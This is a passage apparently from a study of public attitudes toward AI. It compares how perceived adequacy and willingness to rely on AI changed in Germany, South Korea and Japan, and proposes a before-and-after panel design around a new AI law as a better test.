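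Changes within countries offer a rough check on the first half of the argument. In Germany, average perceived adequacy fell from 4.1 to 3.7 and willingness to rely on AI fell from 4.2 to 3.6, which fits the argument. In South Korea, perceived adequacy rose from 3.4 to 4.0, but willingness stayed at 4.1. In Japan, perceived adequacy rose from 3.3 to 3.5, but willingness fell from 4.0 to 3.3. Three countries are too few to refute the argument, especially when new AI products were changing people's experience at the same time. A better test would follow the same people before and after a new AI law took effect and compare them with similar people in a country that had not changed its law.
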